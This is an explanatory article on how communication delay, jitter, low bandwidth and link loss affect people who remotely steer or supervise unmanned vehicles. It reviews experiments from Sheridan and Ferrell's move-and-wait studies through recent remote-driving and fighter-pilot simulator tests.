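# Communication delay and link loss in the remote supervision of unmanned vehicles

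## What can go wrong between an operator and a remote vehicle?

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, car, boat or other machine that moves with nobody aboard. Most still have an operator, who may be a few hundred metres away or on another continent. A direct radio link, satellite channel, mobile phone network or cable connects the operator to the vehicle, often with several of these in series. This link carries commands to the vehicle and returns video and instrument readings. It can be slow or erratic, carry too little data, or fail completely. How much that matters depends on how much the vehicle controls itself.

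### One aircraft, three ways to fly it

*Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes control of a robot as a scale from pure teleoperation to full autonomy. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large US Air Force drone, has flown at several levels between the two.

In teleoperation, a person continuously steers a remote machine while watching its sensor feed. Crews have traditionally landed the Reaper this way, using a direct radio link from a station near the runway. After takeoff, they handed the aircraft to another crew, often thousands of kilometres away, who flew the mission by satellite and handed it back for the landing. Most Reaper crews had never landed one. According to Munguia in *SLR*, an article from the Air Force wing that flies the Reaper, two crews were needed because of the time delay in the satellite link.

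In supervisory control, a person sets goals and steps in at intervals while the machine closes its own control loop. Many times a second, it measures where the vehicle is, compares that with where it should be, and corrects the difference. The Reaper's newer automatic system controls the aircraft this way during takeoff and landing. The 556th Test and Evaluation Squadron's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* describes a test in which a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada used the system over a satellite link, with no landing crew at the airfield. The crew still watches, and Munguia writes that it can intervene immediately, but its commands take time to reach the aircraft by satellite.

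On-board autonomy is a vehicle's ability to carry out a task using its own sensors and computing, without the link to its operator. A Reaper drone that loses its satellite connection automatically flies a route its crew loaded in advance. Engineers call a programmed response like this lost-link behaviour.

The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which an operator is "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes the control loop itself. The operator can therefore send commands occasionally but must receive reports continually. Mosaic warfare, a US concept of fighting with many small units that commanders combine and recombine with the help of machines, does not rely on continual reports. Its planners expect jamming to break the links and want the units to keep fighting while humans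 supervise them only occasionally.

### Four faults

Delay, also called latency, is the time between sending a command and seeing its effect. Distance sets a minimum delay because no signal travels faster than light, and everything the signal passes through adds more. For a remotely driven car on a mobile network, *5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale* (2026) divides the total into delays from processing, the radio link, the transport network that connects the masts to the core network, and the core network itself. Each relay must receive, process and resend every packet of data, so the delay grows with the number of relays and the traffic queueing at them. Video adds further delay because one computer must compress each frame before sending it and another must decompress it on arrival.

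Jitter is variation in delay. Congestion causes it because queues lengthen and shorten. Connecting over the public internet also causes more jitter than connecting to a control centre inside the mobile operator's own network. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri and colleagues (2025) filmed a running clock through a car's camera and compared it with the picture on the operator's screen. Across 100 readings, the video lagged by an average of 202 milliseconds (ms), but individual readings ranged from 150 ms to more than 300 ms. Each reading could be wrong by up to 17 ms, which is far too little to explain the spread.

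Low-orbit satellite links are prone to jitter because the satellites cross the sky in minutes, so the network has to keep reassigning users to new ones. *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) cites long-term measurements in which latency on Starlink, SpaceX's low-orbit service, varied more than on ground networks and had frequent outliers. By contrast, Speedify (2026), a company that sells software for combining internet connections, found 1.2 ms of jitter on Starlink and 2.5 to 7.3 ms on three US mobile networks. These findings can both be true, because a rare large jump, which would matter more to a driver, barely affects an average of small moment-to-moment changes.

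When bandwidth is too low, the link cannot carry enough data each second, and video suffers first because it needs the most. Chen and colleagues calculate the data rate of monochrome video by multiplying the frame rate, the resolution and the number of bits that record each pixel's brightness. At 30 frames a second, 640 by 480 pixels and 8 bits per pixel, video needs about 74 million bits a second before compression. Reducing it to 10 frames a second and 320 by 240 pixels cuts that to a twelfth, but makes the picture jerky and coarse. Distance, terrain and buildings weaken the signal and so reduce how much data it can carry. Jamming drowns out the signal with radio noise deliberately transmitted on the same frequencies. Military users also face restrictions on which frequencies they may use.

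Link loss is an outage during which neither commands nor reports get through. Anything that degrades a link can also cut it if severe enough. A document for the 2023 conference of the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, lists interference and changes in how radio waves propagate as two causes of link loss in drones. It notes that aviation standards require the aircraft to enter a "Lost C2 Link" state (C2 is command and control) once an interruption lasts too long. An intermittent link alternates between outages and working periods. Speedify's figures for 5,806 Starlink users in late September and early October 2026 provide a peacetime example, with 3.2% downtime, or about 46 minutes a day, though the company has an interest in that number looking large.

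Some links degrade, while others fail abruptly. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Modena, Italy, in which a car driven at about 30 km/h sent the same video over 5G and over short-range radio to receivers along the road. The short-range radio delivered nearly every packet where it had a clear view, but failed abruptly behind buildings at certain junctions. 5G covered almost the whole route, but often delivered only about 90% of packets between tall buildings and at complicated intersections, partly because other customers were using the same network.

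One fault can also cause or amount to another. A receiver can smooth out jitter by holding early packets until the late ones arrive, but this delays the whole picture. Heavier compression saves bandwidth but takes time. Low bandwidth also adds delay, because each picture takes longer to send. For someone who is steering, data that arrive too late are effectively lost. When Cauchi and colleagues counted the video that got through, they excluded any packet that took longer than 100 ms.

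### Adding up the delay

A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 km above the equator, where it matches the Earth's rotation and so appears stationary from the ground. A command relayed through it to a vehicle travels about 72,000 km, which takes 0.24 s at 300,000 km a second. The picture of the result takes another 0.24 s to come back. Signal travel alone therefore takes 0.48 s per round trip, and better electronics cannot shorten it.

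Real satellite links take longer than the signal's travel time alone. Ookla, which measures internet connections, found median latencies of 683 ms for HughesNet and 684 ms for Viasat, two geostationary services, in the first quarter of 2025 (RCR Wireless, *Speeds are up, but latency, uplink drag down non-LEO satellite performance*). About 200 ms of each figure comes from something other than the satellite hop. Military drone links also cross ground networks between the control station and the satellite dish. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 s for drones beyond the horizon, or 0.5 to 2.0 s for the round trip, and at the low end almost all of the delay is travel time.

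Starlink's satellites fly at about 550 km, so the same four legs (up and down, then up and down again) take only about 7 ms, a small part of the total delay. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025) reports that airline passengers' connections averaged 44 ms over Starlink and 703 to 757 ms over its rivals. Starlink's own median was 25.7 ms in July 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Starlink* (2025), while Speedify's users got 54 ms in the autumn of 2026. The delay depends a lot on where the signal comes down. *A Multifaceted Look at Starlink Performance*, a 2025 slide set, describes a dish on Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, whose traffic passed from satellite to satellite and reached the ground near Germany.

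Direct radio is faster still. In the Modena test, the roadside radio added 2–3 ms to the video delay and 5G added 18–20 ms. The camera, encoding and screen together added another 150–160 ms, for a total of 152–180 ms. Cauchi and colleagues put the total at 162–178 ms and judge it good enough for remote driving, although it exceeds the 100–150 ms that their introduction gives as the usual target. Both totals cover only the video's trip from the road to the operator.

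Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delay from the operator's steering to the car's response and back to the operator's monitor. They fixed motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and to the car's. When the car's wheel moved, a light came on in front of its camera, and a sensor on the operator's monitor detected the light on the screen. The car was stationary in a Luxembourg car park and connected over a commercial 5G network.

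| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Operator's wheel registers the movement | 5 |
| Software at both ends handles the command | 20 |
| Network carries the command | 10 |
| Car's steering responds | about 270 |
| Camera captures the result | about 120 |
| Software in the car prepares the video | 39 |
| Network carries the video | 15 |
| Software at the station unpacks it | 11 |
| Monitor displays it | 8 |
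| Whole loop (parts rounded) | 499 |

The network accounts for 25 ms of the 499 ms total delay. Provost and colleagues could not measure the two largest items directly and calculated them by subtraction, and the steering figure comes from one research car with one steering controller. Their earlier method, which used a cruder sensor, gave close to 800 ms for the command half of the loop alone. Still, half a second of delay can build up inside the equipment at either end even when the radio link works almost perfectly.

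With the roadside radio's 2–3 ms in each direction, the same car's loop would shrink only to about 480 ms. Over a geostationary satellite, it would grow to about 950 ms at the physical minimum delay, or to nearly 1.2 s with the 683 ms that Ookla measured. In a short-range system, the camera and the steering motor are therefore the first places to look for ways to reduce delay. Over a geostationary satellite, the link is the largest source of delay, and the only ways around it are a lower orbit or a machine that needs less steering.

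### What half a second does

A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 m every second. With a delay of 0.5 s, it travels about 14 m between the operator's turn of the wheel and the first picture of the result. If a child steps into the road, the car also travels those 14 m while the picture reaches the operator and the braking command reaches the brakes, and it travels further during the operator's reaction time. With the 950 ms delay of the satellite case, the 14 m becomes 26 m.

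A slower vehicle travels less distance during the delay. Testouri and colleagues calculated that at 30 km/h their vehicle travelled about 1.7 m during the 202 ms video lag, and they considered their system safe below 20 km/h.

Delay affects a remote driver more than a supervisor because steering is a series of small corrections, each based on the result of the last. If the picture is half a second old, the driver sees no effect from a first turn of the wheel and adds a second, and then both take effect. The delay recurs with every correction, so operators with long delays fall back on move-and-wait, in which they make a small movement, stop and look at the result. A supervisor who tells the car to stop at the next lay-by incurs the delay only once. The car makes its own lane-keeping corrections on board, so a satellite link's half-second delay does not affect them.

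Jitter, limited bandwidth and link loss also affect remote driving more than supervision. Jitter prevents a driver from getting used to a steady lag, but it makes little difference to a supervisor whether an order to stop at a lay-by takes 300 ms or 600 ms to arrive. Steering requires live video, while a destination and a short status report can be sent over a very low-bandwidth link. If the link fails, a teleoperated car at 100 km/h has no driver. A supervised car can continue for as long as its neglect tolerance lasts, which is the time a machine can go without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

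Robotaxi companies have arranged their remote work to allow for delay and link loss. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes the replies seven US companies gave to a Senate inquiry in early 2026. Remote staff generally don't control the steering or brakes, but give the car guidance when it is stuck or its software is uncertain. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 ms to at least 300 ms; Waymo's were 150 ms for staff in the United States and 250 ms for staff overseas. Tesla lets its staff drive a car directly, but only up to 10 miles an hour, a speed at which the car travels about 2 m in half a second. Several companies' cars pull over if the link fails or the delay grows too long.

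Delay can also make a remote assistant's advice out of date, and no study or federal standard has established how much delay makes the advice dangerous. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Senator Markey's office suggests that the assistant may have seen an old image because of a slow connection, but offers no evidence for this.

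## How does delay affect a person who steers by hand?

Research on delayed control began with plans to control machines on the Moon from Earth. A radio signal takes about 1.3 s to get there, so an operator would wait at least 2.6 s to see the effect of any command. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested how much a delay slows a simple task done with a remote manipulator, a mechanical arm that copies the operator's movements. They found that, in some circumstances, they could use measurements that did not depend on delay to predict how long a task would take with delay.

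The prediction worked because people behaved consistently. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested both simple and complex tasks, and most operators adopted a move-and-wait strategy without prompting. Engineers call each small movement in this strategy open-loop because the operator gets no feedback while making it.

### What move-and-wait costs

If an operator works this way, the delay adds one wait for each separate move:

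T = T0 + N × d

If the person waits out the delay after each move, a task takes T = T0 + N × d, where T0 is the time it takes without delay, N is the number of separate moves and d is the round-trip delay. A task with 60 s of movement and 12 moves takes 60 + 12 × 3 = 96 s when the delay is 3 s. Over a geostationary satellite with a delay of 0.7 s, it takes about 68 s. With a delay of 6 s, roughly that to the Moon through a relay satellite, it takes 132 s, and the person is waiting for more than half of that time.

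The formula leaves out the operator's reaction time after each wait and anything that changes during the wait. If both effects are small, halving the number of moves, N, saves as much time as halving the delay, d.

N rises mainly with the precision a task requires. Black (1970) tested this in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a thesis that Sheridan supervised. Black's arm could move and turn in every direction, whereas Ferrell's could only move in two directions and grasp. To delay the camera's picture, Black recorded it on video tape, which ran 26.25 inches to a second recorder that played it back 3.5 s later. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easy and a hard version. In the hard peg task, the hole was only an eighth of an inch wider than the peg.

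Over 360 trials, half of them with delay, completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. Carrying an object across the table took a few large, careless moves, while lining it up took many small ones, each followed by a 3.5 s wait. The delay therefore consistently increased the share of total time spent on final positioning. All three students adopted move-and-wait without being told about it. Their first movements were too large in every direction, but they overshot less with practice.

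Waiting took skill because the remote arm copied the operator's hand, which had to stay still for 3.5 s at a time. Breathing alone could move the hand enough to spoil a fine alignment. Operators' hands drifted more when they were tired, and a longer delay would have allowed more time for drift.

### Why continuous steering overshoots

Unlike a block on a table, a moving car or aircraft keeps moving while the operator waits, so the operator has to keep steering from an old picture.

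Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, studied delayed steering for NASA two years before Sheridan and Ferrell's paper. Two engineering students at Stanford turned a knob to steer a line representing a vehicle on a screen. A second line represented the road and moved from side to side in a pattern of four overlapping waves. Adams delayed the vehicle's response by up to 6 s and moved the road at several speeds.

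In one version, a student tried to keep the two lines together with no view of the road ahead. Knowing about the delay, he turned the knob too far to catch up, then tried to stop early to avoid overshooting. With 6 s of delay and a slow road, he gave up following the curves and moved in a series of steps that matched only their extremes. With 3 s of delay and a road twice as fast, the vehicle swung almost exactly opposite to the road. This happened because the quickest of the four waves repeated every 7.5 s at that speed, so a vehicle that trailed it by 3 s plus the student's reaction time was nearly half a cycle behind.

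Overshoot can also appear on a perfectly straight road. Suppose a vehicle is off its line by a distance x, and the driver steers it back at a speed proportional to the distance on the screen. With a delay d, the sideways speed at time t is

dx/dt = −k × x(t − d)

where k measures how hard the driver corrects. If k × d is below about 0.37, the vehicle returns to its line without crossing it. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it crosses the line, swings back and eventually settles. Above 1.57, each swing is bigger than the last.

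A driver who steers back at 1 metre a second for every metre of error (k = 1) begins to overshoot at a delay of 0.37 s and loses control at 1.57 s. One who corrects twice as hard reaches those points at about 0.18 s and 0.79 s. These delays include the driver's reaction time, so the link delay at each point is shorter. Real vehicles are also harder to steer than the equation implies, because turning the wheel changes a car's heading first and its position only afterwards. Adams's students made larger errors when he added a similar extra step between the knob and the vehicle's position.

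The equation implies two remedies. The driver can correct more gently, which usually means driving more slowly, or make one correction and wait to see its result before making another, which is move-and-wait again. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) automated the second remedy with an "act-and-wait" strategy that works on top of a remote driver's own steering to keep it stable.

People still stop and start when they control a modern robot arm with a delay. In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation* (Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher, 2020), 21 people guided a robot arm by moving a hand controller through the air, with a total delay of about 90, 250, 500 or 750 ms. As the delay grew, people increasingly moved in bursts, and when they traced a written letter "h" they tended to run further past the top of its loop. Nobody managed to put two foam blocks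 into a bin within a minute when the delay was 500 ms or more.

Rakita and colleagues also tested a robot that responded at once but moved slowly, so that it fell behind the operator's hand by comparable amounts. Performance did not collapse in the same way, and tracing tended to become more accurate as the robot got slower. People learned to exaggerate their movements to pull the arm along. A slow robot starts moving in the right direction immediately, so the operator can tell that a command has worked. With a delayed robot, the operator sees no movement at first and is tempted to add a second command to the first. The two kinds of lag are therefore not equally harmful, even when they are the same length, which matters when adding up delays.

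### How much delay it takes

Several recent experiments have looked for the delay at which performance starts to suffer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked 10 people to drive a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick, as quickly and accurately as they could. The delay between the joystick and the robot ranged from 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms. As the delay rose, average speed fell and the robot strayed further from its route. On both measures, the step from 200 to 300 ms was the first to cause a statistically significant drop in performance.

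The participants also wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. Signals that other researchers have linked to mental workload changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms. The participants may therefore have been working harder to compensate at delays too short to make their driving measurably worse.

Chen and colleagues propose 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, partly because they found no significant change in speed or brain activity between 400 and 500 ms. This is weak evidence for a limit, because a study of only 10 people could easily miss a real difference between two neighbouring delays. Even if drivers had stopped adapting at 400 ms, that would show where their compensation ran out, not that 400 ms is safe.

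Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, tested the effect of delay without human drivers. In 180 simulated runs, 30 in each of six conditions, a fixed program steered a car at a target speed of 30 km/h, using only delayed video to find the lane. The total delay in the table is the sum of the typical measured video and command delays, including the system's baseline delay. The last column gives the distance from the lane's centre that the car exceeded only 5% of the time in the runs it completed.

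| Video delay added (ms) | Command delay added (ms) | Total delay (ms, approx.) | Runs completed | Distance off centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71 | 100% | 2.30 |
| 75 | 0 | 145 | 93% | 2.73 |
| 150 | 0 | 220 | 50% | 3.91 |
| 225 | 0 | 296 | 37% | 9.25 |
| 150 | 75 | 294 | 30% | 4.64 |
| 225 | 100 | 395 | 10% | 13.15 |

The first 75 ms of added video delay reduced the number of successful runs by two out of 30, and the next 75 ms reduced it by another 13. That was the steepest drop in Khalil and Kwon's results, although they place the collapse later, between 150 and 225 ms. The car began to fail on curves, where it steered for a stretch of lane it had already passed, overshot and corrected too late.

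Two conditions had a total delay of about 295 ms. Nearly all of it was in the video in the first condition, while more than a quarter was in the commands in the second. The car completed 11 of 30 runs in the first and 9 in the second, too small a difference to mean much. This fits Adams's 1961 argument that the driver has to compensate for the same total delay wherever in the loop it occurs. The average distance off centre was smaller in the second condition, but this is misleading because the worst runs ended early and dropped out of the average.

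These percentages do not predict how people would perform. The software had no reaction time, which helped it, but it could not adapt to the delay or take a bend more carefully. The simulation shows that a steering loop can go from nearly always working to failing half the time when delay increases by no more than 75 ms, even without human variability.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, November 2026) describes a test in which operators moved a simulated robot hand to a random position and angle as fast as possible. There were 10 trials for each combination of target size (2, 4 or 8 cm) and added delay. Delay mattered most in fine work. For the 2 cm target, the average time rose from about 13 s with no added delay to 26 s at 200 ms and 62 s at 800 ms. Operators overshot, waited for the picture and reversed. Reducing the delay below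 about 100 ms brought little improvement.

By Sheridan and Ferrell's formula, the 13 s added by the first 200 ms of delay would take 65 waits of 0.2 s each, and the 49 s added by the full 800 ms would take about 61 waits of 0.8 s. Time therefore rose almost linearly with delay, as the formula predicts, but the number of waits is implausible because nobody makes 60 separate moves in a 13-second reach. More likely, the operators did not stop fully between moves, and the delay caused extra errors that they had to correct.

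The formula fits much better when the moves are distinct. In the Maniformer study, each extra 100 ms of delay in the robot's gripper added about 200 ms to the time needed to pick up an object and put it down. The gripper closes once and opens once in that task, so N is 2.

### Fighter pilots with delayed controls

The most demanding of these experiments studied delay in dogfights, where the target moves unpredictably and neither aircraft can stop. *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency* (Thirtyacre, 2021) tested 29 experienced US fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator. Each pilot flew 12 one-on-one fights against a computer-controlled opponent, for a total of 348. The delay between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's response was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 1.25 s, and the pilots did not know which delay they would get. Each pilot flew twice with each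 delay, starting one fight at high speed and the other at low speed.

In the high-speed fights, the aircraft began 3.5 nautical miles apart and flew at each other at 450 knots. In the low-speed fights, they began side by side, 2,000 feet apart, at 250 knots. Thirtyacre scored their relative positions at three moments near the end of each fight and took the average. A score of 1 meant the pilot was directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 meant the pilot was directly in front. He excluded one pilot, who had lost sight of the opponent in several fights and sometimes hit the ground, so the average scores below come from the other 28.

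| Delay (s) | High-speed fights | Low-speed fights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.539 | 0.659 |
| 0.25 | 0.491 | 0.616 |
| 0.50 | 0.387 | 0.568 |
| 0.75 | 0.314 | 0.453 |
| 1.00 | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| 1.25 | 0.133 | 0.189 |

At a delay of 0.25 s, the drop in score was not statistically significant at either speed, and pilots often did not notice the delay. Beyond that, the low-speed score fell with each increase in delay. The high-speed score levelled off between 0.5 and 1.0 s, and about half of its total decline came between 1.0 and 1.25 s.

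Thirtyacre thinks the plateau comes from how the pilot maneuvers during the fight. At high speed, a pilot can hold one long, steady turn and adjust only how tight it is. Delay makes no difference as long as the commands stay the same. In a slow fight, the pilot has to keep rolling the aircraft to change the direction of its turn, and the delay affects every roll. Thirtyacre therefore advises pilots with more than 0.25 s of delay to choose the fast fight.

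He also reports no significant difference between delays of 0 and 0.5 s in the high-speed fights, but half a second may well be harmful there too. The average score fell by 0.152 over that range, compared with a significant drop of only 0.091 in the low-speed fights. The high-speed scores varied more from pilot to pilot, so a drop had to be larger for the same test to detect it.

At shorter delays, pilots rolled past the angle they wanted or stopped short of it. From 0.75 s, they also lost control of their airspeed because the throttle and speed brakes responded late. They spent most of their time trying to complete one manoeuvre and only occasionally checked what the opponent was doing. Thirtyacre compares this to a moving version of move-and-wait. He limited the experiment to delays of up to 1.25 s because, in preliminary tests, delays of 1.5 s or more commonly made the aircraft swing violently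 as pilots overcorrected, and several flew into the ground.

The scores stayed above zero even at 1.25 s, so on average the pilots still held the better position. Thirtyacre warns against taking comfort from this, because he had deliberately given them a superior aircraft, like the combat drones he expects in future. They pulled turns of up to 11 g, or eleven times the force of gravity, while the opponent never exceeded 7.3 g. The drop in score matters more, and it was 0.406 at high speed and 0.470 at low speed. Two equally matched aircraft should score about zero against each other, so he would expect one with a delay of 1.25 s to score about −0.4 in a high-speed fight and probably lose.

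The true loss in an even fight could be greater than that. At long delays, pilots relied most on the aircraft's extra performance to escape from bad positions, which they could not have done in an ordinary aircraft. The computer opponent was also sometimes predictable. On the other hand, pilots had only 10 minutes to practise, and one of them averaged 0.668 at 1.25 s, better than the typical pilot with no delay. Pilots used to aircraft that need only small stick movements seemed to cope better, while those used to large movements often overcontrolled. That agrees with the steering equation, although Thirtyacre calls the evidence anecdotal.

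Thirtyacre gives a round-trip delay of 0.5 to 2.0 s for military drones beyond the horizon. Delays in the lower part of that range already make a pilot lose position in a dogfight, and his pilots could not fly by hand with delays in the upper part. He suggests that the aircraft manage its own airspeed and that the pilot have a predictive display, which shows where the vehicle is expected to be now.

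### Steady delay and varying delay

All of these experiments kept the delay constant during a run. Real links also have jitter, and its effect depends on how the operator works.

With move-and-wait, jitter may add little time. Suppose the delay in the earlier example averages 3 s but varies between 2 and 4 s. If the operator can see each movement finish, the waits still average 3 s and the task still takes about 96 s. But sometimes the operator cannot tell from the picture whether the machine has finished moving or has yet to receive the last command. An operator who always allows for the longest delay waits 4 s after each move, and the task takes 108 s.

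Continuous steering should suffer more from delay. According to Adams, a driver copes with a late picture by remembering the commands sent since it was taken and working out where they must have put the vehicle. To do this, the driver must know how old the picture is. In the remote car that Testouri and colleagues tested, the video lag varied from 150 ms to more than 300 ms. At 30 km/h, a car travels 1.25 m in 150 ms, so even a driver who knew the average lag exactly would misjudge the car's position as the lag changed.

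One of Adams's results also suggests that people do better with a delay they can recognise. His first student scored little better with a delay of 0.25 s than with 0.5 s, and sometimes worse. Adams thought that people have difficulty identifying so short a delay, so the control felt sluggish and the student overcompensated. Half a second was long enough to notice and allow for. This result comes from one student, and the second student eventually overcame the problem. Still, if a delay of definite length is easier to handle, one that keeps changing should be harder.

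This is why it can help to hold early packets to smooth out jitter, even though the average delay gets longer. Whether it does help depends on the total delay that results. Going from a varying 50–100 ms to a steady 100 ms should barely affect driving, judging by the thresholds above. Going from a varying 150–300 ms to a steady 300 ms keeps the driver constantly at the end of the range where Chen and colleagues first saw driving get worse. Khalil and Kwon deliberately left jitter out of their simulation, so their collapse point applies only to a steady delay. On a jittery link, the collapse could come at a lower average delay.

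### Why there is no single threshold

The results appear to conflict. Ten people driving a simulated robot got measurably worse at delays between 200 and 300 ms. Fighter pilots often failed to notice a delay of 250 ms, and students stacked blocks successfully with a delay of 3.5 s. Rakita and colleagues cite a study in which people completed robotic surgery tasks with a delay of 500 ms. At the same delay, none of their own participants could put two foam blocks in a bin within a minute.

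Some of the disagreement between studies comes from whether they count the delay already in their systems. Khalil and Kwon's "150 ms" was about 220 ms with that delay included. Chen and colleagues give only the delay they added. The research car that Provost and colleagues measured in Luxembourg had a loop delay of 499 ms with a good network connection, so adding 200 ms would bring the total to about 700 ms. A threshold for added delay is of little use for a vehicle unless the vehicle's existing delay is also known.

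The tasks also differed in speed, and operators can usually tolerate more delay in slower ones. Adams expected that at very low speeds his students could have stayed on the road almost all the time, because the vehicle would hardly have moved before the delayed picture arrived. Thirtyacre's pilots, however, coped better with moderate delays in the faster fights. The rate at which a pilot has to change the controls matters more than airspeed.

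Tasks that need more precision have a lower threshold because the operator has to correct smaller errors. The 200 ms delay that doubled the time to reach a 2 cm target would matter less with an 8 cm target. In Black's experiment, the delay impaired performance most in the last inch or so of each task. An operator could therefore drive a robot across a field over a slow link without much trouble and then struggle to get it through a gate.

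Practice helps an operator cope with delay, within limits. Black's students practised for four and a half hours before he began recording, while Rakita and colleagues' participants practised picking up a block between one and three times. One of Adams's students improved his time on target by 7% after an hour and a half at a delay of 3 s. With practice, an operator learns to make movements of the right size and to stop adding commands while waiting. Practice cannot shorten the wait, and it helps less against an opponent who does something new.

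The largest difference between these tasks is who sets the pace. Black's students could take as long as they needed, so a delay of 3.5 s slowed them but did not stop them finishing. Rakita and colleagues gave people one minute, so those who worked too slowly failed. In a dogfight, the opponent sets the pace, and pilots lost control of the aircraft at less than half the delay that the students had worked with. A remote driver has partial control of the pace. On an empty track, the driver can slow to a crawl or stop after every movement, which makes driving similar to Black's task. In traffic, other road users limit how much the driver can do this, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop at all.

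## What does degraded video cost the operator?

Video can arrive on time and still be too poor to work from. When a link cannot carry full video, engineers have to reduce the frame rate, resolution, colour or field of view, or compress the picture more. The best choice depends on the operator's task.

### What to cut

Suppose a camera films at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, as in the earlier monochrome example, but in colour, with 24 bits per pixel instead of 8. It produces about 221 megabits a second (Mbit/s) before compression. The last column shows how much an encoder would have to compress each version to fit a 2 Mbit/s link.

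| Change to the picture | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Compression needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 221 | 111 to 1 |
| Half the width of view, same detail | 111 | 55 to 1 |
| 10 frames a second | 74 | 37 to 1 |
| Monochrome, 8 bits per pixel | 74 | 37 to 1 |
| 320 by 240 pixels | 55 | 28 to 1 |
| All four changes | 3 | 1.5 to 1 |

Lowering the frame rate or removing colour saves less data than the table implies. Encoders such as H.264 send mainly the differences between frames, and those differences grow when the frames are further apart. Encoders also usually store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so there is less colour data to remove.

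Choosing a better encoder can avoid some of these cuts. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) describes a test that merged a car's three front camera views into one video. H.264 and its successor H.265 gave better and steadier pictures than MJPEG, which compresses every frame separately. But H.264 and H.265 encode most frames as differences from other frames, so one lost packet can spoil the picture until the next complete frame arrives.

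Widening the view without adding pixels needs no extra data, but it leaves fewer pixels on each object. A person half a metre wide, standing 50 m away, spans about seven pixels in a 50-degree view that is 640 pixels wide. In a 100-degree view, the same person spans fewer than four.

### Driving

Low frame rates slow remote drivers down before they cause obvious mistakes. In their 2006 review for the Army Research Laboratory, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by French, Ghirardelli and Swoboda in which people drove a ground vehicle remotely at 2, 4, 8 or 16 frames a second. At 2 and 4 frames a second, drivers took longer to finish the course and reported a higher workload, but their navigation errors were not significantly greater. The experimenters recommended at least 8 frames a second. In another study in the review, McGovern found no loss of driving performance when the rate fell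 from 30 frames a second to 7.5.

*Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007) surveyed more than 50 studies and found strong support for a higher threshold of about 15 frames a second in many tasks, with acceptable performance at about 10. The survey covered many kinds of hand-eye task, some of which need faster feedback than driving round a course. In one study in the 2006 Army review, people tracked a moving target about as well at 14 frames a second as at 28, but did worse at 7. Another found that remote manipulation suffered at 5 or 6 frames a second and became almost impossible below 3.

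The frame rate a driver needs should also depend on speed. At 8 frames a second, a car travels about 1 m between pictures at 30 km/h and 3.5 m at 100 km/h. Each picture also gets older until the next one replaces it. At 5 frames a second, this adds between 0 and 200 ms to the delay, or 100 ms on average, so a low frame rate also acts like jitter. A driver whose link is already slow can therefore tolerate less of a drop in frame rate.

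Field of view affects steering too. Van Erp and Padmos (2003), in *Image parameters for driving with indirect viewing systems*, tested drivers who could see the road only through a camera, in a simulator and in real vehicles. Widening the view from 50 to 100 degrees improved their control of the vehicle's sideways position. Showing the scene at half its natural size made their course less stable and led them to overestimate speed and distance. On a screen of fixed size, doubling the field of view roughly halves the size of everything shown, which can offset some of the benefit of the wider view.

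### Judging distance and slope

A sharper picture may do little to improve an operator's sense of distance. The 2006 Army review cites an experiment by Thompson and colleagues in which people underestimated distances in virtual scenes compared with real ones. The error was consistent whether the scenes were photographs, crude computer graphics or wireframe drawings. A flat picture lacks the depth information that comes from the two eyes' different views, and a narrow one also cuts off useful surroundings.

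Movement gives the operator some of the missing depth information, because nearby objects shift across the view faster than distant ones. This may be why people in one study judged depth and their own motion less well at lower frame rates.

Stereo video uses a second camera to restore the difference between the two eyes' views, but it can nearly double the data. The evidence that it helps is mixed. Scribner and Gombash found that remote drivers hit fewer obstacles with stereo video, while a study of shipboard cranes found no benefit. Stereo did help people track a target when the video ran below 7 frames per second. On a link with limited bandwidth, however, sending the second picture might force the frame rate that low.

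Slope is hard to see even in good video if the camera tilts with the vehicle. At Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, operators mistook evenly sloping ground for level ground and rolled their vehicles over. In a later experiment, a display that used a tilt sensor helped operators choose flatter, more direct routes. A tilt reading takes only a few dozen bits, and it can help operators judge slope more than extra video would.

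### Finding targets

Someone searching for a stationary object needs detail more than smooth motion. Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, summarise an experiment in which people identified targets faster and more accurately in colour than in shades of grey. When participants could trade resolution against frame rate, they most often chose high resolution and a low frame rate. In another experiment, people searching for targets from a drone were equally efficient at rates between 0.5 and 24 frames a second, although they rated their own performance higher at the faster rates.

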